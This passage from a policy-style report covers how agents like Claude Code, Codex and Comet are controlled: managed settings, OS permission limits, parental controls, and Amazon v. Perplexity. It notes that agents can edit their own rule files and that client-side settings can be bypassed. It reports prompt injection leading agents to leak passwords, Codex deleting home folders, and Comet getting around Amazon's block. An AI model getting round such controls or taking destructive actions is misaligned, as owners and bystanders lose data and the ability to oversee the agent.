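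A less intrusive option would be for the phone to keep the record and for investigators to obtain it with a warrant, as they already can with other files on a phone. Investigators would then search a particular suspect's phone rather than every owner's. But the search would come after the harm, and an owner who expected it could erase the record first.

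## Company computers: managed agent settings and endpoint security

People who run an AI agent on their own computer can change its rules and delete its logs, but employees using a company laptop often can't. The employer owns the machine, the IT department usually holds the administrator rights, and the company can keep the agent's settings and logs where the employee can't alter them. Companies have long protected the settings and logs of endpoint security software, such as antivirus and intrusion detection on individual computers, in this way. They now use many of the same tools to control coding agents.

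### How an employer sets the rules in Claude Code

A company can deliver managed settings to Claude Code from Anthropic's servers or install them on each computer. Server delivery requires a Team or Enterprise plan. Someone with the "Owner" role in the company's account writes the settings on Anthropic's website. Each employee's copy of Claude Code downloads them when it starts and checks for changes every hour. The IT department can instead install settings on the computers by using its device-management software or placing a file in a system folder.

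A short example file from Anthropic stops Claude Code from reading two files, turns off bypass mode, and makes the program ignore all permission rules from employees or projects. Without that last setting, employees can add to the company's lists but not remove anything from them, according to Anthropic's overview for administrators. For example, an employee couldn't lift the company's ban on reading a password file, but could add a rule allowing the agent to run any Python program. About half of Claude Code's users had written allow rules of some kind by June 2026, so a company that allows this should expect its staff to do it.

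Managed settings override an employee's own settings files, a project's settings files, and any options typed when starting the program. For a few settings, Claude Code will accept an employee's choice if it is stricter. For example, an employee can turn off certain features the company permits, but can't turn on ones it has disabled.

Claude Code looks for managed settings first from the server, then from device management, then in a managed file. By default, it uses the first source that contains any policy and ignores most settings in the others. If a company has installed a long, strict file on every laptop and a manager later uses the website to choose a default model, the server settings become the active source and most of the strict file stops applying. Claude Code displays no warning, although its `/status` command lists the sources it skipped. Since version 2.1.242, administrators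 have been able to combine the sources, in which case the strictest value usually applies for settings that lock something.

Some companies need both routes anyway, because a file on a laptop doesn't affect sessions that run on Anthropic's computers. Those sessions can get their rules only from the server.

### When the settings don't arrive

If Claude Code can't reach the server when it starts, it uses the copy of the settings it saved last time. On a new computer, which has no saved copy, Claude Code normally warns the user and starts without the server's settings, though any settings installed on the computer still apply. Even when the connection works, a session can open shortly before the first download finishes and run briefly without the company's restrictions.

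A company can close this gap with the `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` option, which makes Claude Code wait for a fresh copy of the settings and exit if it can't get one. Claude Code saves the option along with the other settings, so it also applies at later starts. To cover the first start, the IT department can install the option on the computer in advance. Anthropic says it can also impose a similar requirement on some company accounts.

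With this option on, nobody in the company can start Claude Code while Anthropic's settings server is unreachable. A bank whose agents work near customer records may prefer losing a morning of work to letting agents run for an hour without rules. A small design studio would probably choose differently. Anthropic's default suits the studio, so the bank has to know that the option exists in order to turn it on.

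If a managed settings file is so malformed that Claude Code can't parse it, the program refuses to start. If only one value is wrong, recent versions usually apply the strictest reading of it. For instance, when a list of forbidden actions is unreadable, Claude Code suspends the list of permitted ones, so that nobody receives the permissions without the limits. Anthropic makes an exception for the setting that stops Claude Code from running when its sandbox is unavailable. If an administrator mistypes that value, Claude Code discards it, because the strict reading could stop every session in the company.

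In an interactive session, Claude Code needs the employee's approval before it applies managed settings that run commands on the employee's computer or redirect its network traffic. An employee who refuses can't use the program. The approval prompt protects the employee's computer if an attacker takes over the company's account, but Anthropic's research on such prompts gives little reason to expect that many people will read it. Settings that only turn off data collection take effect without a prompt.

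### Requirements and defaults in Codex

OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes "requirements", which are limits that users can't override, from "managed defaults", which are values that apply each time Codex starts but that users can change during the session.

If a company makes the sandbox a managed default, an employee can still switch to full access, and Codex returns to the sandbox the next time it starts. If the company makes the sandbox a requirement, Codex rejects the switch, falls back to a permitted value and notifies the employee. In July 2026, Codex deleted some users' home folders, mostly in full access mode. A requirement would have blocked that mode, which employees could still have turned on under a managed default.

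Codex's requirements can come from OpenAI's servers, from Apple's system for managing Macs, or from a file on the computer, and Codex combines them setting by setting. If the server has a rule about the sandbox but none about web searches, Codex uses the server's sandbox rule and can take the web search rule from the file. This is safer than Claude Code's default, where adding one minor setting in one place can switch off a whole policy in another.

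An employer can also require Codex to ask before running certain commands, or forbid them. These rules can't grant permission, and when several cover the same command, the most restrictive one applies. One of OpenAI's examples forbids the deletion command `rm` and suggests `git clean -fd` instead. But `git clean -fd` also permanently deletes files, in this case any that haven't been added to the version-control program Git, so an agent that followed the suggestion could still destroy a morning's work. Like AgentWall, these rules match the wording of a command rather than its effect.

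In June 2026 OpenAI said its servers delivered requirements to Codex on a "best-effort" basis. If Codex had no valid saved copy and couldn't download one, it ran without them. For business accounts, at least one version has instead refused to load its configuration. A company that depends on these requirements should therefore test the version it uses, or install the requirements directly on its computers.

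### What the employer can see

In May, OpenAI (2026) described how it manages Codex for its own staff. It requires the sandbox, lets the agent contact approved websites, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Its endpoint security software can record that a program started, a file changed or a connection was attempted. Codex's logs add what the employee asked for, which actions were approved, and what the tools returned. When the endpoint software raises an alarm, an AI system reads the Codex logs and passes its analysis to the security team, which decides whether the agent was attacked, made a mistake or did what it was told.

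Records of this kind would have settled most of the open questions about the attack on Scott Shambaugh, if they had been stored where the agent's owner couldn't reach them. A company that sends its agents' logs to a central system still has them after an employee wipes a laptop.

This reduces employees' privacy. OpenAI's published set-up logs the full text of its staff's prompts, while its documentation advises customers not to log prompts unless company policy explicitly allows storing them. People tell agents a lot in passing, including things about their health and their colleagues. A company could learn what an agent did from the commands alone, but it often needs the prompt to determine whether the employee asked for it.

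### How firmly managed settings hold

Anthropic calls settings delivered from its servers "a client-side control, not a security boundary", because the program that enforces them runs on the user's computer. On a computer the user's company doesn't manage, the user can defeat them even without administrator rights. Anthropic recommends installing the settings through device management wherever stronger enforcement matters, since the operating system then protects them from ordinary users.

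That protection depends on the employee not being an administrator. An administrator can edit the installed settings too, although Anthropic notes that device-management software can restore the original settings on a schedule. Many companies give software developers administrator rights because they need to install and change programs. Managed settings are therefore weakest for the employees most likely to use a coding agent.

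Managed settings are still useful because most employees don't want to bypass their employer's software controls, and one who does risks their job. With these settings in place, an employee can't remove a protection with a careless click. They would have to breach company policy deliberately, which is much rarer and much easier to discipline. For restrictions that must stop even a determined employee, the company needs limits enforced on other machines, such as a read-only database account. It also needs to control which other agents its staff can install, because Claude Code's managed settings apply only to Claude Code.

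### Tamper protection in Microsoft Defender

Antivirus makers have faced a similar problem for years, because malicious programs often gain administrator rights and then try to switch off the antivirus. Microsoft's Defender antivirus has a feature called tamper protection, which stops users or programs from switching off protections such as real-time scanning, cloud checks and updates. If a program tries to change one of these settings through the usual administrative tools, Windows ignores the change, even if the program has administrator rights.

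On a private computer, Microsoft turns tamper protection on by default, and an owner with administrator rights can turn it off in the Windows Security app. While it is on, the owner can still change Defender's main settings by hand in that app, but other programs can't change them, even when they run with the owner's rights.

On a computer that a company manages, the security team controls Defender's tamper protection from a central console, and a local administrator can't turn it off in the app. If a technician needs to change Defender's settings to fix a fault, the security team can put that one computer into "troubleshooting mode" for a few hours, after which Windows restores the company's settings. Attempts at tampering raise an alert in the console, so the security team can investigate even those that fail.

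Tamper protection makes interference harder and more visible, though attackers have repeatedly found ways to disable security products from inside the Windows kernel.

AgentWall and OpenClaw both keep their rules in files that an agent may be able to edit, because the agent runs with its owner's rights. A maker could instead follow the home version and accept looser rules only through a screen that a person has to operate. The owner would lose only a few seconds. This would be harder to enforce against an agent that can move the mouse and click buttons, so the confirmation would have to appear somewhere the agent can't reach. By default, Windows already shows its requests for administrator approval on a separate, protected desktop where ordinary programs can't click.

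### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty update to Falcon, a security program that companies had installed on their computers. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments and operations.

CrowdStrike regularly sent Falcon small files describing new kinds of attack to look for. According to the company's own investigation, one kind of detection rule was defined with 21 pieces of information, but Falcon's code supplied only 20. Earlier rules had never used the last one, so the mismatch went unnoticed until a new file did use it and Falcon tried to read memory it shouldn't have. Because part of Falcon's code ran inside the Windows kernel, the error crashed the whole computer instead of just the program, and many machines crashed again each time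 they restarted.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but most computers that had already crashed couldn't stay running long enough to download a correction, so technicians had to repair many by hand, one at a time.

Customers could choose to run an older version of Falcon so that others would discover any faults first. That choice did not cover the files of detection rules, which went to everybody at once. IT departments that had deliberately stayed one version behind still received the faulty file within minutes.

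This arrangement made sense because a file describing a new attack is most useful in the first few hours, and customers who delayed it would have been exposed for longer. But CrowdStrike could have sent the file to a small share of computers first and watched what happened, which would have taken little extra time and probably prevented most of the damage. It adopted staged releases afterwards and gave customers control over when they receive such files. Microsoft began working with security companies to let their products run outside the kernel.

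Delta Air Lines, which cancelled about 7,000 flights, sued CrowdStrike in October 2024 for losses of more than $500 million. CrowdStrike argued that its contract limited any liability to a far smaller sum. Delta said it had turned off automatic updates and had never agreed to this one. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed most of Delta's case to proceed, including claims of gross negligence and computer trespass. The trespass claim is more relevant to agents because it treats an unwanted change to protective software as an intrusion, even when a trusted supplier makes it.

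A faulty rule for an agent should do less harm, because Claude Code and Codex run as ordinary programs and a bad setting would normally stop the agent but leave the computer working. Anthropic's decision to discard a mistyped value that could halt every session in a company reflects the same concern about one error spreading everywhere. Managed settings that run commands are the exception. Claude Code can run a company's script after every file edit on every employee's computer, so a mistake in the script could damage files across the company within an hour or so. Anthropic advises administrators to try changes on a test machine first.

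### What Microsoft and Apple have done about agents

Microsoft and Apple can set limits beneath the agent, in the operating system. In late 2025, Microsoft added a Windows setting called "Experimental agentic features". As Microsoft first described it, only an administrator could turn the setting on, and doing so turned it on for everyone who used the computer. Agents that use the feature run under their own accounts, so Windows can give an agent fewer rights than the person it works for and record whether the agent or the person took an action.

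The setting was still off by default in October 2026, according to *AI apps want the keys to your computer* (Komando, 2026). Once someone turns it on, agents can work in the Documents, Desktop, Downloads and Pictures folders. Those folders hold most of what people care about losing, so the separate account protects the system and other people's files more than the owner's own. The feature also applies only to agents designed for it. A program such as OpenClaw, installed in the usual way, still runs with the rights of whoever started it.

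Apple is concerned about permissions that Mac owners have already been giving to agents. Since 2019, macOS has required the user's consent before an app can open certain files or control other apps, as Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS* explains. One permission, Full Disk Access, removes nearly all of these limits. Apple created it so that backup programs could copy everything.

*Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access* (Gruber, 2026) quotes a notice in which Apple warned developers that some apps were using Full Disk Access in ways that exposed files, mail, messages and browsing history without users fully understanding it. Apple expected the danger to grow as agents became more capable. It also pointed out that access to someone's messages compromises the privacy of the people they write to. Those people never see a permission screen, and the computer's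 owner cannot consent for them.

Apple began testing the new controls in November, in the second trial version of macOS 27.3. They apply to Full Disk Access and to the permission that lets an app control the computer. Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, sets out what an owner must now do to give an app access to everything:

1. Add the app to the list in System Settings. The button that macOS highlights offers access to chosen folders only.
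2. Click "Bypass System Protections" instead.
3. Confirm separately, with a red button, for each type of data the app could reach.
4. Click "Turn On Full Disk Access", which becomes available only after all the confirmations.
5. Enter a password and confirm once more.

A warning sign then stays beside the app in the settings. Apps that already had permission keep it, so the new screens don't affect agents that people approved before the update. Makers of backup programs and assistive technology can apply to Apple for an exemption from the new steps.

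Tsai, who develops Mac software, complained that apps couldn't ask for the particular folders they needed, and that owners couldn't let an app read a folder without also letting it change the contents. Apple seems to have addressed the first complaint quickly. *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps* (Pandey, 2026) reports that by early December, a further beta let apps request specific sensitive folders. *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access to Specific Private Folders* (Levytam, 2026) adds that the new prompts show how many emails or messages an app could reach. A figure like "41,000 emails" helps people judge a request in a way that a command like `python3 setup.py` does not.

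There is a reasonable case for making the decision this laborious. Gruber observes that many people learned their habits on an iPhone, where an app can't read their email even if they agree to everything it requests, and that they assume a Mac protects them in the same way. In October he also worried that Apple would go too far and cripple tools that experts rely on, but after seeing the trial version he concluded that it gave users more control. *The Reason Apple Doesn't Want You Handing Your Mac's Full Disk Access* (Bonnett, 2026) likewise describes the changes as speed bumps, not an outright ban.

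Apple's screens may work better than an agent's approval prompts because an owner goes through them once for each app rather than fifty times in a session. Nobody has yet published evidence on whether people read them. The screens also control only whether an agent can reach files, so an agent with access to the Documents folder can still delete the wrong file there.

Apple has gone further in protecting the operating system's own files. According to Six Colors (2026), macOS stores much of the system on a sealed part of the disk that it checks for tampering, and even administrators have less power than they once did. An owner can still turn off the main protection, but only by restarting the Mac in a special recovery mode. No agent is running at that point, so a person at the keyboard has to make the decision.

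### Where the comparison with antivirus fails

Security software needs Full Disk Access, the permission that Apple is warning people about. ThreatDown tells its customers that its program can't scan large parts of a Mac without it, and Apple's settings screen lists security software as a proper use of the permission. An antivirus program and an AI agent can be hard for the operating system to tell apart, since both may read all the owner's data. They differ in what the owner expects them to do, which the operating system can't observe.

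The comparison between an agent's safety layer and antivirus software fits some cases better than others, because antivirus software mostly blocks programs the owner doesn't want, while a safety layer often blocks a step in something the owner asked for.

| What the agent is about to do | Did the owner want it? | Closest equivalent in endpoint security |
|---|---|---|
| Send out passwords because a web page told it to | no | blocking a program that steals passwords |
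| Delete the wrong folder while tidying up | wanted the tidying, not the deletion | stopping a trusted program that has gone wrong |
| Delete a folder the owner has named | yes | warning about a risky download, which the owner can overrule |
| Publish accusations about a stranger on the owner's instructions | yes | stopping an employee from sending out confidential files |

The case for something like endpoint security's tamper protection is strongest for prompt injection. The owner and the maker both want the attack to fail, so both benefit from a protection that neither the agent nor the attacker can switch off.

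The comparison with antivirus software weakens when the owner wants looser rules. People rarely want a virus, so few turn off their antivirus to let one in. Someone whose agent keeps stopping has a reason to loosen the rules every day, and the record of Claude Code's users suggests that many will. Antivirus software sometimes blocks a pirated game or a security testing tool, and its users then try to turn it off, but with agents such interruptions are part of ordinary use.

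Antivirus software and an agent's safety layer also need different information. A program that steals passwords is harmful on almost every computer, so a security company can identify it once and protect millions of customers. But the same deletion command may be routine on one computer and disastrous on another, so a central supplier can't identify the harmful cases with a list, and a classifier would have to know what the user meant. Frequent outside updates are therefore less valuable for an agent's safety layer than for antivirus software, while the risk of a bad update remains. That is a reason to let customers test and delay changes to an agent's rules, unless a change blocks an attack already under way.

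The last case in the table resembles the controls that companies place on their staff without needing the employees' agreement. An employer can justify such controls because it owns the computer and may be held responsible for harm that employees cause in the course of their work. Neither reason gives a maker the same authority over a private owner's machine. A parent's claim to manage a child's device rests instead on responsibility for the child.

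## Parental controls: rules set on one person's device by another

Parental controls are settings that let a parent restrict what a child can do on a phone, computer or online account. Families have used them since the 1990s, so they provide a long record of one person setting rules on a device that another person uses. Parents usually choose from the restrictions a product's maker offers, and legislators increasingly require makers to offer particular ones.

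### France: the maker must offer a control

France passed its parental control law in March 2022, and it took effect on 13 July 2024. The French government's *Decree No 2023-588 of 11 July 2023* (2023) sets out the details. When someone first starts a new phone, tablet, computer or games console, the device must offer to turn on parental controls. These must be able to block downloads of content that French law restricts for minors, and access to any such content already on the device. The controls are free, and users don't have to turn them on.

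The required functions must run on the device without sending the child's personal data to a server. This means they don't send reports to anyone, unlike the client-side scanning that Apple planned. Makers can add functions that need an online account, but they can't use the child's data for advertising.

The law doesn't ensure that a parent makes the decision. The offer to turn on the control goes to whoever sets up the device, who may be the child, and the decree's list of minimum functions doesn't include anything to stop a child from turning the control off later. Studer and Noël (2022) explain in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission mixte paritaire* that, under the compromise between the two chambers of parliament, removing the control must be free wherever it is technically possible, and shops may still sell computers without an operating system. Noël, the Senate's negotiator, wanted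 to help families without intruding too far into the relationship between parents and children.

In June 2026, ANFR, the agency that enforces the law, published its first assessment, *Parental controls*, which reports that four of the 11 products whose cases it had closed broke the rules. Some didn't offer the control at first start-up, and some filtered downloads badly. One of the four was the iPhone 16, which didn't always offer the control when the user was a minor over 15. Apple corrected this in iOS 26, according to ANFR's *Update of Apple iPhone 16 following a non-compliance related to parental controls*. Eleven products are too few to show how much of the market complies, but ANFR checked that the companies it had warned made the corrections.

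ANFR now wants a person with parental authority to carry out the set-up. It also wants the controls to manage screen time and to block developer mode, which would provide modest protection against tampering. Studer acknowledged in 2022 that parents mainly used parental controls to limit screen time, but he feared that requiring this function would conflict with European law, so the compulsory minimum leaves it out. ANFR also considers the €7,500 fine too low. The agency's power to take a product off the market is probably a much better deterrent.

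### California: an age signal for apps

California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043), passed in 2025, applies from 1 January 2027. When someone sets up an account on a device, the operating system must ask for the main user's age. It then tells apps and app stores which of four brackets the user falls into: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. The act doesn't require the device to block anything, but developers must request the user's bracket when someone downloads and opens their app. The law then treats them as knowing the user's age range, so they can't claim they didn't know it under other laws that protect children.

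The legislature has already amended the Act through AB 1856, which became law on 10 September 2026. CalMatters (2026) reproduces the bill's successive drafts. Under one draft, the signal would also have gone to browsers and websites, but lawmakers dropped that provision. The final text deletes a definition that limited "user" to children, so an adult who sets up their own computer must also give an age. For devices set up before 2027, operating system providers have until July 2027 to offer a way to enter one.

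Under the Act, only an adult or the child's parent is supposed to enter the age, but the operating system doesn't have to check who is typing. A 14-year-old with a new laptop can enter an adult's birth date, and no one will tell the parents. An app's developer must disregard the signal if it already has clear and convincing evidence of a different age. Companies that try in good faith to comply aren't liable for a wrong signal. Otherwise, the state's Attorney General can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. Because the penalty applies per child, a large company could owe far more than the French fine.

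AB 1856 also addresses a complaint from Linux developers, who had asked how volunteers could run an age-signalling system. The Act's definition of an operating system provider now excludes anyone who distributes "an operating system or application" under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it. CyberInsider (2026) reported that both chambers passed the bill with no votes against, and that it does not name Linux or any particular licence.

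That wording may exclude more than lawmakers intended. Novaknown's *California’s ‘Linux Exemption’ May Be Much Bigger Than Linux* (2026) points out that the wording exempts the distributor, who might qualify by distributing just one open-source application. Microsoft and Google publish open-source programs, so either could try to claim the exemption for Windows or Android. A court would probably resist a reading that left the law with almost nobody to regulate, but none has ruled yet. By contrast, PC Gamer's *Linux manages to avoid the age verification apocalypse* warned that SteamOS, which combines Linux with closed software from the games company Valve, might still have to comply.

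The digital-rights group EFF (2026) dropped its opposition to AB 1856 because of the changes, though it still considers the original Act a threat to anonymity, privacy and security. The exclusion seems to cover only the duties of operating systems. If a free agent such as OpenClaw were distributed through an app store, its developers might have to request an age signal that a Linux computer is not required to send.

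### ChatGPT: a link that the teenager can end

OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) explains that either the parent or the teenager can invite the other, who must accept before their accounts are linked. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off features such as voice and image generation. The teenager can't change these settings while the accounts stay linked.

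A teenager can unlink their ChatGPT account from a parent's at any time. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, the parent then receives a notification and loses control of the settings. Any further response is up to the family. That seems reasonable for a 17-year-old, who will soon have full control anyway, but a parent of a 13-year-old might want controls that are harder to remove.

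Parents can't read the conversations. OpenAI alerts them if its reviewers find signs of serious self-harm or disordered eating, or if it deactivates the child's account over conversations about violence. These alerts stop if either the parent or the child unlinks their accounts.

Some protection doesn't depend on parents. OpenAI was already estimating users' ages when it launched a separate, more restricted version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. Users get that version automatically if they give their age as 13 to 17 or if OpenAI's system estimates that they are under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The estimates can be wrong, as TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) notes. If OpenAI mistakes a linked teenager for an adult, the parental controls end. The parent can't correct the mistake because only the account holder can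 complete the age check, and a teenager who likes the adult version has little reason to complete it.

The controls also cover ChatGPT Work, which can run code and visit websites. A parent can stop its code from connecting to online services and can turn off its built-in browser. Network access and the browser are both on by default, so a 14-year-old's agent can use the public internet unless a parent changes the settings. Blocking the code's network access doesn't block the browser, search or plugins.

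Even a careful parent may struggle to keep track of the defaults. An earlier OpenAI help page, *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, listed training on teenagers' conversations as off by default, while the later page lists it as on. The earlier listing may have been an error, since a picture in the launch announcement showed the setting on.

| | France | California, from 2027 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
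| Who provides the control | device makers, with help from operating system suppliers | operating systems, app stores and developers | OpenAI |
| Who switches it on | whoever sets up the device, if they accept the offer | whoever sets up the account must enter an age | OpenAI applies the teen version; parent and teenager agree to link accounts |
| Can the child avoid or leave it? | depends on the device | by entering a false age at set-up | can end the link, but not simply opt out of the teen version |
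| Who is told | nobody | apps and app stores learn the age bracket | the parent, if the teenager unlinks or OpenAI finds a serious danger |

### How many parents use the controls

Surveys suggest that about half of parents use some kind of control. The Family Online Safety Institute, an American non-profit whose members include large technology companies, reported in 2025 that 51% of parents used controls on tablets, 47% on smartphones and 35% on games consoles. In France, Ipsos' *Parents, Enfants & Numérique* (2024), which Google supported, also concluded that parents underused the tools available to them. Parents may slightly overstate their use of controls, since few like to admit that they use none.

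Far fewer parents use controls that require linking two accounts. Snap's chief executive told the US Senate in January 2024 that about 200,000 parents used the supervision tools in Snapchat, an app with around 20 million American teenage users. That is a tiny share, even allowing for parents with several teenagers. On Snapchat, as on ChatGPT, the teenager has to accept the parent's invitation.

Some parents don't know there is any AI use to control. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed American teenagers aged 13 to 17 and their parents about AI, with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points for each group. According to CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives*, more than half of the teenagers had used chatbots for schoolwork and about one in ten had received emotional support from one, but many parents were unaware of their children's use.

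Some parents don't understand the services well enough to set the controls. The French data protection authority, CNIL (2025), says most of what teenagers do online is beyond adults' competence as well as out of their sight. It also found that teenagers accept the need for some limits. For ChatGPT, parents must first link the accounts and then find the right settings, which Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* says can be tricky for people who don't know the program.

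Default settings have a large effect on how many households use parental controls. In Britain, the main internet providers began asking new customers in 2013 and 2014 whether they wanted a family filter on their home connection. The regulator, Ofcom, reported in July 2014 that only 4% to 8% had one at three of the four largest providers, while TalkTalk, which had offered its filter for longer, reached 36%. Sky then started switching its filter on for customers who ignored the question. By the end of 2015 Ofcom put Sky's take-up at 30% to 40%, compared with 6% at BT, which still only asked. Many of these homes had no children, so low take-up doesn't necessarily mean neglect. But Sky's increase over 18 months probably reflects the new default rather than a similar rise in customers' concern about their children.

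The same pattern appears on Instagram, which teenagers use themselves. In September 2024, Instagram began placing them in restricted accounts by default, and users under 16 needed a parent's permission to loosen the restrictions. By April 2025, according to its owner Meta, 97% of users aged 13 to 15 had kept the restrictions. This figure doesn't separate the effect of the default from that of the permission requirement, and it leaves out teenagers who gave a false age.

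### Whether filters reduce exposure

Turning on an internet filter doesn't guarantee protection. In *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (2018), Andrew Przybylski and Victoria Nash analysed existing survey data on nearly 19,000 young people in the European Union and found a small protective effect at best. They estimated that between 17 and 77 households would have to use a filter to keep one young person from seeing sexual material. Their second study, of 1,004 British adolescents and their caregivers, followed an analysis plan published in advance and found that filters made no meaningful difference.

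An important weakness of the method is that some parents install a filter because their child has already seen something upsetting, which would make filters look less effective than they are. The children also reported their own exposure, and a filter at home doesn't block anything on a friend's phone. But if filters worked nearly as well as their sellers suggest, two samples of this size should have shown a clearer benefit.

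Later research is more mixed. Mariya Stoilova, Monica Bulger and Sonia Livingstone reviewed 40 studies in *Do parental control tools fulfil family expectations for child protection?* (2024). Some of the studies linked controls with fewer risks, others found no effect, and others found harm, such as conflict between parents and children or fewer chances to learn online. The tools, ages and dangers varied too widely for a single effect size to be meaningful. Few studies assigned controls to families at random, the best way to separate a control's effect from a family's reasons for choosing it.

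Instagram's restricted accounts show that a popular default can still protect poorly. In September 2025 Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, and several research and child-safety groups published tests of 47 of Instagram's safety features for teenagers. They judged that 30 were missing or ineffective and only eight worked fully. Meta disputed the findings, and Béjar has long criticised the company, but the tests are at least a reason not to treat Meta's 97% figure as a measure of safety.

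### What carries over to agents

A law could require every agent to offer approval prompts or a sandbox when someone first starts it, as France requires devices to do with parental controls. An authority could check compliance by testing the agent, much as ANFR tests phones.

But the British filters suggest that an offer alone would protect few people. Owners who install an agent want it to start working, and many would decline anything that delayed it. An offer is enough if legislators only want owners to have a choice, but if they want most agents to run with a check, the check has to be on by default. Legislators should say which they want, because a regulator could report perfect compliance with the French rule while most families had no controls switched on.

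The effort a control takes also matters after installation. If an owner has to configure it separately for the browser, the shell and each plugin, it will have gaps, as ChatGPT's two switches for its agent do. A single setting that blocked all of the agent's internet access would be cruder, but more people would use it correctly.

The poor results for filters are weaker evidence about agents. A curious teenager can borrow another device or search for a way around a filter. An agent normally doesn't try to escape its owner's rules, and a sandbox restricts every command the agent runs inside it. Owners who keep finding ways to turn off checks that annoy them are more like the teenager.

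### Why an adult owner is different

Parents may restrict a child's choices for the child's own good because children can't yet judge every risk and their parents are responsible for them. Neither reason applies to an adult who runs an agent on their own computer. Restricting that person for their own benefit is paternalism. The philosopher John Stuart Mill made the classic objection to it in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that a person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant". He excluded children from this principle.

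Mill allowed some intervention. If someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them, a bystander may pull them back, because they don't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is dangerous but not certain to collapse, the bystander should warn them and let them decide. Later philosophers call the first kind of intervention soft paternalism, since it protects people from choices they haven't really made. Hard paternalism overrides a choice that someone has made with full knowledge.

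A safe default is easy to defend on these terms, because an owner who has never opened the settings has made no decision for it to override. Mill also made an exception for people too excited or absorbed to think properly. An owner clicking through the fiftieth approval prompt of the day may be close to that state, so the maker has a reason to interrupt a drastic command even when the owner has just clicked "accept".

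A check that an informed owner can't remove is much harder to justify. Supporters of hard paternalism point to seat belt laws, which most people accept although they mainly protect the person wearing the belt. People underestimate rare disasters, and a small inconvenience can prevent a loss they would bitterly regret. Agent users seem to make such mistakes too, judging by the testers who approved most of the dangerous commands shown to them. But unlike a death in a car crash, a bad deletion can often be undone with a backup. The right restrictions for an agent also depend on what is on the computer, whereas a seat belt suits almost every driver. And to make a check permanent on a private machine, a maker or government would have to take some control of the machine from its owner, which would reduce privacy and interfere with every other use of it.

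Adults who distrust their own judgement can ask for help instead. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature lets an adult name one person whom OpenAI may notify of a serious suicide risk. An agent could similarly let its owner give a friend the password for its riskiest settings, or have any change wait until the next day. Because the owner would choose these limits, the objection to paternalism would largely disappear.

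That objection doesn't apply when the agent endangers somebody else. A parental control mainly protects the child who uses the device, and that child usually bears the harm if it fails. An agent can also harm outsiders, as the attack on Shambaugh showed, and Mill's principle permits restrictions on an adult to prevent such harm, even if the adult fully understands and accepts the risk. So the case for a check that the owner can't remove is strongest for actions that affect other people and weakest for deletions in the owner's own folders.

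Even a rule with a good reason behind it may be unenforceable. A parent who finds that a child has removed the controls can take the phone away, but nobody has that kind of authority over an adult whose agent has harmed a stranger, so the companies whose websites the agent uses may have to stop it.

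## Amazon v. Perplexity: who acts when the agent runs on the user's computer

Amazon sued the AI search company Perplexity to keep the agent in its Comet web browser off Amazon's website. In August 2026, an American appeals court decided that when the agent clicks through a web page on its user's computer, the user is the one acting, at least under the laws against hacking.

### How Comet shops

Comet runs on the user's own machine and loads pages as any other browser does. It also has an optional agent called the Assistant. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes the system as the court understood it. Suppose a user who has logged in to Amazon asks the Assistant to find printer paper:

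1. The browser requests a page from Amazon's servers and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it, with the user's request, to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers work out what to do next and send back an instruction, such as to type "printer paper" in the search box.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which requests the next page from Amazon.

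The user sets the goal, and Perplexity's servers determine many of the steps. The browser on the user's machine sends every request to Amazon, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

Perplexity receives screenshots of a logged-in customer's account. Amazon (2025) objected in a letter to Perplexity on 31 October 2025 that the company's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe.

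### Amazon's objections and the March injunction

Amazon's main objection was that Comet's agent passed for an ordinary shopper. Browsers normally send each website a line of text, the user-agent string, that identifies the program. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent. Amazon's complaint, quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around it.

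Amazon also argued that Comet was a worse way to shop because, for example, it didn't offer to add a product to a delivery that was already on its way. That seems a matter for the customer, who can stop using Comet. Amazon has a stronger interest in knowing which visitors are agents, since it has to deal with fraud and mistaken orders. It also earns money from advertisements that an agent may ignore.

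Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, and on 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order until the court decides the case. Chesney found the question close but thought Amazon would probably win. Amazon hadn't authorised Perplexity to enter customers' accounts, and in her view a customer's permission couldn't replace Amazon's. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, paused the order before it took effect.

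### Why the appeals court disagreed

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. A company suing under the CFAA must also show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. On 4 August three Ninth Circuit judges lifted the injunction. They concluded that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers, so Amazon's claim would probably fail.

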